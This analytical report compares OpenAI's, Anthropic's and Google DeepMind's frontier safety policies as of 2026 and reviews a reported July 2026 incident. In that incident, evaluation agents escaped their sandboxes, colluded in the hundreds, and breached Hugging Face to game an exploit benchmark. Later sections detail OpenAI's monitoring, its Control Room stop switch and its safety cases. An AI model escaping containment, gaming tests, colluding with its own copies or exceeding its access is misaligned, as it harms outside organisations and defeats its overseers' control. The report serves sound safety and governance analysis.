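Anthropic divides the work differently in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, also has a role.

| | OpenAI (v2, April 2025) | Anthropic (v3.4, July 2026) |
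|---|---|---|
| Main occasion for a review | Each release the framework covers | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Can review and reverse decisions | Receives the decision and the report; must approve, along with the Trust, if the case depends heavily on risks from competitors |
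| Outside review of the reasoning | Optional | Compulsory if the Trust asks, or if a report with significant redactions covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research |
| What employees see | A summary on request | The unredacted report for at least 200 people, a lightly redacted one for most staff |
| Who changes the policy | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |

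Anthropic gives people outside management more chances to object. Its staff criticise each draft Risk Report, and their comments go to the chief executive and later to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust approves the choice of reviewer. But the executives have normally approved the report before Anthropic sends it to the board, and reviewers receive it within a week of the board. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly, so they usually comment on a decision the company has already made.

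OpenAI ties its review to the release more closely than Anthropic does. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, although its Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployments. In its reports, Anthropic also judges whether the benefits justify the risks. This differs from judging whether the risk is below a limit, because a company could accept a large risk if it expected large enough benefits.

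Google DeepMind relies on committees. Version 2.0 of its framework (February 2025) had internal governance bodies approve the company's response when a model came near a threshold. It gave three councils as examples, but an outsider could not tell which would prevail if two disagreed. The test in version 3.0 is whether the company deems the risk acceptable, which again leaves the standard to the committee's members.

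### What "sufficiently minimized" means without a number

A risk limit specifies both how bad a harm is and how likely it may be. OpenAI has defined severe harm, but it doesn't say how likely such harm must be before the company has to hold a model back. Two executives could both follow its framework even if one accepted a one-in-a-hundred chance per year and the other insisted on one in a million.

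Other industries do set figures for acceptable risk. Aviation regulators expect makers of large airliners to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Because no single reactor has run for that long, engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, then combine the estimates.

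A developer could do something similar. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to use a model to build a weapon. The safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 50 of those who get through causes a disaster they could not have caused without the model. The expected rate is 200 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.04 disasters a year, or one every 25 years. To meet the nuclear benchmark of one in 10,000 years, the safeguards could let through only one person in 40,000. These inputs are invented, but writing down such estimates would let a critic dispute the number of attackers separately from the quality of the safeguards.

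A rough numerical range for the risk would be more useful than a verbal description, although a precise-looking figure could create false confidence. Past failure rates predict less about misuse than about machinery, because attackers deliberately search for requests that the filters miss. OpenAI already sets numerical targets for individual safeguards, but it does not state how those targets relate to the chance of severe harm.

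Anthropic has described its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions about misaligned models in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that its tests have missed. If they do, it considers the resulting catastrophic harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. These phrases could fairly be read as 5% and 60%, which gives a 2% chance of unmitigated misalignment (0.05 × 0.4), or as 1% and 80%, which gives 0.2% (0.01 × 0.2).

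### Twelve frameworks scored against established risk management

The lack of a numerical limit on risk is a weakness across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, and used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement for each of their 780 judgements.

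Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. To check whether higher scores were realistic, the researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

Stelling and colleagues examined companies' rules for deciding whether a model may proceed. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. OpenAI is clearer about who makes the final decision, but its framework leaves that person wide discretion.

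The companies also scored badly on oversight of their decision-makers. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, so it scored 75% on that criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned related roles and scored 25% each, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The governance results are harder to excuse than the others. Companies can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, but they need no scientific advance to appoint a risk officer and say who can block a release. The imagined company would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%.

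The percentages measure how closely written policies match one group's criteria, and they are weak evidence of the actual danger. Companies may do more or less than they write down. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by several SaferAI researchers, so readers who doubt that nuclear power is a good model for AI will give the totals less weight. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its score for Anthropic applies to the older version.

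Several of the twelve companies measured their risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both have provisions for such comparisons.

### OpenAI's exception for a less careful competitor

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge its model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if four conditions hold:

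1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another frontier developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.
2. It assesses that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

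Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced a change, but not the assessment of overall risk, which would be much harder to check because OpenAI gives no figure for it and requires no outside opinion. Suppose ten successive adjustments across the industry each raised the total risk by 5%, an amount each company considered too small to matter. Together they would raise it by about 63%.

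Even without this clause, rival models affect OpenAI's decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers their risk in its ordinary judgements about safeguards. OpenAI must tell the public when it lowers the level of safeguards it requires. That duty doesn't clearly apply when the group finds existing safeguards sufficient partly because a competitor's model is already available, though a cautious company would disclose this too.

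### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic loosened its commitment further than OpenAI did. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It dropped this unconditional, unilateral promise in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. The total risk depends on every frontier developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in July 2026 that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

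The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. At the highest level, for instance, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

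In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on them in public. Such goals can drive useful work, but missing one would not stop a release. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

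Anthropic still promises unconditionally that, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* that the commitment to pause was gone. The unconditional commitment is gone, but an appendix contains promises that depend on competitors.

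| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, delaying as needed |
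| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the conditions in the other rows, though it does not appear in Anthropic's appendix. It describes a close race with at least one careless competitor, when commercial pressure to release would be greatest.

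"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning, referring only to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of automation and in a way that looks likely to accelerate further. A model that is dangerous only because it can help design a new pathogen does not trigger either promise to delay.

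#### The revisions since version 3.0

Anthropic made four revisions between April and July 2026, and none of them restored the old pledge. In version 3.1 (2 April), Anthropic clarified the research threshold and stated that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which it said was already true under version 3.0. Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

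Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the research threshold again. Under the new wording, a company whose overall progress stayed steady would not cross it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The two promises to delay depend on this threshold, so changing its definition changes when they apply.

#### A test in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the definition. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that the company warned in a stock market filing on 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, then treated the threshold as met in an amended filing on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing the finding on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.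 A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic was cautious in declaring a threshold met before any current model reached it, and this counts against the suspicion that it narrowed the definition in July to avoid crossing the threshold. But the declaration does not clearly oblige the company to delay anything. Its promise as a leader applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. Anthropic's other promise applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor has the risk contained.

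The finding affects what Anthropic discloses more. For this threshold, the company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and get an outside review of its Risk Reports. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, promising a report on where the company stands against its policy. He was responding to a review by METR, which had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

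### Whether a lone delay lowers the total risk

Anthropic's argument for conditional promises is strongest for misuse. Suppose five companies offer models that would be equally useful to someone building a weapon, and one model has poor filters. The attacker will use that one. If one of the other four companies withdraws its model until its filters improve, it inconveniences its customers but hardly affects the attacker.

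The argument weakens if the withdrawn model is better than the alternatives, since the attacker then has no full substitute. It is also weaker for misaligned models, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to break out of its controls. These risks therefore add up across developers. If each of five developers had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster this way, the chance of at least one would be about 4.9%. If one developer stopped, it would fall to about 3.9%. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish misuse from misalignment, although OpenAI could easily limit the exception to misuse.

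Anthropic's concern about losing its ability to do safety research applies mainly to a pause in training, because a company that only delays a release can keep studying the model. Delaying does reduce the revenue that pays for research, and Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. But this also gives the company a financial reason to believe that delaying would be pointless.

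Critics object that every developer can use the same reasoning. Suppose company A blocks 99% of dangerous requests and B releases a comparable model that blocks 90%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, A could drop to 91% and still be more protective than B. If B has a similar clause and C blocks only 70%, B could drop to 71%, and A could then follow. Each company would remain more protective than the one it cited, but safeguards across the industry would weaken towards the level of the least protective developer. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might stop this, but only if each company considered how weakening its own safeguards would lead others to weaken theirs.

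Companies also know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. A rule for such cases should therefore specify what the company does when it isn't sure. OpenAI's rule is safer on this point because it requires rigorous confirmation, which puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to lower its safeguards. Anthropic's first two promises require a delay only if the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so they don't require one when it is unsure.

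Neither side has much practical evidence yet. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen, and in September 2026 OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its first model at the Critical level. The argument for an exception is good for misuse risks that a competitor's model already creates in full, but poor for risks from a company's own misaligned model. No developer should be the only judge of which kind of risk it faces.

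Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Requiring all developers to do so would remove the main reason for the exception.

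### How quickly the baseline moves

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, make these comparisons more urgent. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. This is a general estimate, so it cannot establish the lag in hacking ability. If the same lag applied, an open model with skill similar to the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, would have appeared around June. An open model comparable to Astra, which was released in September, would follow in January 2027.

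Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies they have downloaded. From the day of its release, an open model at the High level would therefore come close to meeting OpenAI's condition about missing safeguards. OpenAI would also easily meet its fourth condition, because almost any filter on a closed model would be "more protective". OpenAI's own assessment of overall risk would be the main remaining restraint.

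OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, but the company considers current competitors when it judges safeguards. A model could therefore keep the same classification for years while the safeguards for it weakened.

A four-month lag also limits what a delay can achieve. Holding back a model for six months would keep its abilities from attackers for about four months if open developers continued at the same pace. Software maintainers could still use that time to fix flaws. Attackers might have to wait longer if open developers learn partly from the outputs of released models, since those developers would then have to wait for the release too.

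### Policies that their authors can rewrite

A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can also change the policy. At OpenAI, an advisory group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides, so the chief executive can change the rules that govern their own decisions. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

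Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its policy. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued, plausibly, that the short deadline had led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. In April 2026 the Trust gained new powers, which made the policy stricter.

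The removal of the pause pledge drew the most criticism. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Monitor.hr's *Čeka se da Claude sam sebi postane šef* reports that about ninety people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, signed a Center for AI Safety statement accusing Anthropic of quietly abolishing its own safety limits while calling on the industry to slow down. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons, but the substance of the complaint is stronger. Although Anthropic could always revise its policy, and version 2.2 already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, many readers had understood the pledge as binding whatever competitors did. If Anthropic wanted a conditional promise, it could have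 stated the condition prominently.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework while its models approach or cross thresholds first outlined in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached Critical with version 2 of the framework apparently still in force. In a separate announcement confirming that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI described the stronger safeguards it required.

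## Which risks and which uses of a model are covered

A developer can keep its promise to hold back dangerous models and still expose people to risks it has chosen not to track, or to risks from a model it never releases. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that the company had no plans to release took part in a break-in at another company.

### Five criteria for tracking a capability

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger of that size still does not automatically bring a model under the release commitment. In version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria:

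1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for frontier AI to cause the harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the size given above.
4. Net new: people could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

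Three capabilities met the criteria in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

The criteria exclude some severe dangers. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting a threshold for release. It cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, and secrecy, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons work outside a classified setting. A release rule based on test results can't cover a danger the developer can't measure, but that doesn't make the danger any smaller. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about such weapons and checks that they do.

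The research categories also include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it. OpenAI considered its account of how self-copying models could cause severe harm too immature to base a threshold on.

#### Persuasion, removed in 2025

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could hold back a model for its persuasive ability, but version 2 dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI said that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit its criteria. It now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

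OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion fails, but it seems to fail several. For example, a government could use a model to run thousands of fake accounts for a year before an election. Governments ran such campaigns before 2021, so only the scale or the cost would be new. The effect would build slowly, which would give journalists and social media companies time to respond. The harm of a stolen election, however serious, is also hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

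*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, objected that persuasion can be an existential danger to children or to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous safety researcher with no tie to OpenAI thought the company's approach was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons.

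The anonymous researcher is right about the ambiguity. Goldman and Kahn mention a study from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots were good at getting people to question conspiracy theories, and a test of persuasive skill could not distinguish this use from propaganda. Radsch's example of authoritarian states is harder to answer under OpenAI's criteria. If propaganda helps a government end free elections, the harm may be irreversible, which would meet the fifth criterion.

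The change also moved the main check on persuasion from before release to after it. OpenAI now looks for users who break its rules once the model is in use, so under the framework no finding about persuasion can delay a launch.

### What OpenAI requires at the High level

For the capabilities it tracks, the protections OpenAI requires depend on who might cause the harm. The table shows version 2's requirements for a model at the High level.

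| Capability | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external deployment | – |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required before external deployment | Required before large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | – | – |

In biology, the main danger at this level is a customer with bad intentions, so use by OpenAI's own staff triggers no extra safeguards. In cybersecurity, however, the model itself could do the damage from inside the company. OpenAI warned in April 2025 that a model able to work alone for long periods might bypass its sandbox (the sealed-off environment that confines it) or the software that monitors it. The company could then become unable to track any of the other risks.

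In the self-improvement row, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Nearly all of that help would take place inside the company, yet OpenAI requires only security controls. It treats this level as the deadline for investing in stronger protection for the next one. The choice is defensible because a good assistant is not dangerous in itself, but a misaligned model could take over much of the company's research without triggering any safeguard in this row. If the model is also High in cybersecurity, the requirements for that area apply to it, and they have covered OpenAI's strongest models since February 2026.

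At the Critical level, OpenAI's rule for all three capabilities is to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach this level for self-improvement if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time comparable progress took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's framework does not define "large-scale" internal deployment, so it is unclear whether the term covers a few hundred employees using a model for coding, or a single researcher running a thousand copies of it overnight.

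### Updates, derived models and released weights

Developers rarely leave a model unchanged after release. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it). OpenAI's framework covers an updated or distilled model if its capabilities have increased by an "unexpectedly significant" amount. Derivatives of a model below the High level ordinarily need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect such an increase.

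Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that the company's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He overstated the change slightly, since the framework still requires the tests, but only if OpenAI suspects that a fine-tuned model's ability has jumped. OpenAI may need to test the model to find out whether it has.

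The exemption matters less for the newest models, because OpenAI now treats its strongest models as High and the exemption applies only to derivatives of models below that level.

Developers can also exclude a model by saying it is not a "frontier" model. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI gave this explanation when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful models.

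OpenAI is stricter about changes in how people can use a model. Its framework covers a model again when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it, adds a major feature or releases its weights, if the earlier reports no longer apply. Before the weights are released, testers should fine-tune the model themselves, because anyone with the weights could do the same.

Other developers draw these lines in different places:

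- Anthropic's Risk Reports (version 3.4, July 2026) mainly follow a calendar instead of launch dates, so they can catch a gradual gain in ability that nobody expected.
- Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September 2025) extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for machine-learning research.
- Meta's 2025 framework limited access to a High-risk model to a core research team, so the restriction applied to the company's own employees as well as the public.

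In an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared three policies and found that they typically called for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. Developers therefore knew from the start that a model could be dangerous before its release. But scheduling tests does not oblige anyone to contain or monitor the model in the meantime.

OpenAI wrote its newer Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) with legal requirements in mind. It covers external deployment, but covers internal use only "in some cases." OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

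### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model drove most of the activity and was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

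Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened and has since deactivated the research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier occasions when OpenAI missed or failed to act on evidence that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The models had also got into other outside organisations' systems.

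No one had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said they did it to get a good result on the evaluation. In July, Fortune described them as looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the set of exploit challenges they were working on. METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Neither account involves a wish to do damage.

METR analysed the incident with Redwood Research, another independent research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents were communicating without permission, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. This undermines a common assumption in safety planning that other copies of a model are unlikely to help one that misbehaves.

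Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. The outside analysis therefore covers the attack but not the period when OpenAI could have prevented it, for which the public depends largely on the company's own report.

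#### How the framework applied

OpenAI could have followed its release rule and still had this incident, because it never decided to release the research model. The damage was also far less than what OpenAI defines as severe harm.

Other parts of version 2 come closer to covering the events. The framework applies to significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. For models at the High level, it also requires security controls during development, including isolated workloads and continuous monitoring of security logs. It requires safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal deployment, but it is less clear whether a test counts as such a deployment. In November, OpenAI defined internal deployment as beginning when employees use a model for practical work, which would exclude an evaluation. A critic could fairly reply that 1,200 agents are large-scale by ordinary standards.

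Good testing practice contributed to the danger, because evaluators use versions of a model that seldom refuse and switch off other protections. A model is therefore often least restrained during the tests meant to establish whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the research model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's article that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

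Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face incident, including one about an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI over what it calls a loss of control, citing 80 incidents.

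### Monitoring models before release

OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to models under development. On 7 August, it announced that it was monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. By 18 August, according to Constantin, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Today reports that OpenAI now also monitors all frontier evaluations and employees' use of Codex, its coding tool.

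OpenAI's monitoring system first uses small classifiers to look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something, other AI models read the model's reasoning and the commands it has run. An investigating agent can then go through the whole record and decide whether to alert a person. Starting with the classifiers, which need little computing power, lets OpenAI run the more demanding checks sparingly, but the monitoring still uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

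OpenAI tested whether the new monitoring would have helped in July by replaying the recorded activity with it switched on. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them. But OpenAI ran the replay after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar failure.

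Better evidence comes from a real incident on 20 September, when monitoring caught a failure quickly, but only after the model had reached the internet. The model, which was still in training, used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. The system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the model had contacted an outside chatbot by then.

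#### A switch for stopping research workloads

In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a system that can stop any research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before returning an answer. The request is denied if staff have stopped the task. According to The Insider, the delay arises because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time.

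OpenAI built the switch into the system that runs the models instead of leaving each research team to make its own. If Control Room fails, or an attacker disables it, the models covered by this rule stop until it is working again. This is the safer default, but one fault could interrupt a great deal of legitimate research. OpenAI also checks for models started outside the system, since the switch has no effect on those.

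If a switch like this had been in place in September and the responder had decided at once, the model could still have kept working for about 19 minutes after it got out: 15 minutes until the alert, three more until the review and 35 seconds for the stop. The stop time therefore matters less than how soon the monitor detects a problem and how long people take to agree that it is one.

### Two pauses in training

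OpenAI also paused some training. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for about two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August. The second pause followed the incident on 20 September and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet access.

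Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop development only at the Critical level. The main model in the July incident was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below that level, so the incident alone did not oblige the company to pause. Astra might have reached Critical, and the evidence about it was a separate reason for caution. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) promised on OpenAI's behalf, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, to slow or stop work on systems the company could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework".

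OpenAI deserves credit for pausing work that its written rules probably allowed, but no rule sets when a voluntary pause should end. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. The run went ahead on 28 August, with no sign that a new version had been published.

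### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September is more systematic. It would require safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. The person building the case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not give the model access to outside systems", breaks it into smaller claims about the sandbox, the monitoring and the on-call staff, and gives evidence for each. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of the overall conclusion.

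*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued for applying the method to training. It said developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

OpenAI's guidelines cover three lines of defence, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out in detail.

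One alignment risk is that a model rewarded for success may learn to cheat. OpenAI recommends cleaning up the training tasks and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, so that cheating is not rewarded. It also advises developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set the levels of recognition that would block further progress.

The guidelines also state that the automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalized a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

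OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of its newest model to attack its own sandboxes and find weak points in their containment. This is sensible because a newer model may be able to escape a sandbox that held an older one. But it means asking a capable model to try to escape, so OpenAI requires a safety analysis first.

Developers should monitor agents with a live system that catches as many harmful actions as possible, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run. They should also store the agents' records in a form that neither people nor the agents can alter.

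These measures are reasonable, and most respond directly to failures OpenAI had just experienced. But the guidelines have two large limits. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

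OpenAI has since put part of the idea into practice. In Control Room, every research task in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, says the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue a run. It also describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Fixed tests can therefore lead a developer to overestimate a model's bad behaviour as well as underestimate it, which is a good reason to also use evidence from training and everyday work.

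### Safety reviews at three stages

On 18 November, OpenAI combined these measures in a description of three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. ITHome reports that OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet and confines models with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers) and network barriers.

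Containment becomes much weaker once employees start using a model for work. The model may then have access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, code and some of its infrastructure, because it could do little useful work without them. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for attempts to bypass restrictions or send confidential data outside the company. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had already introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use.

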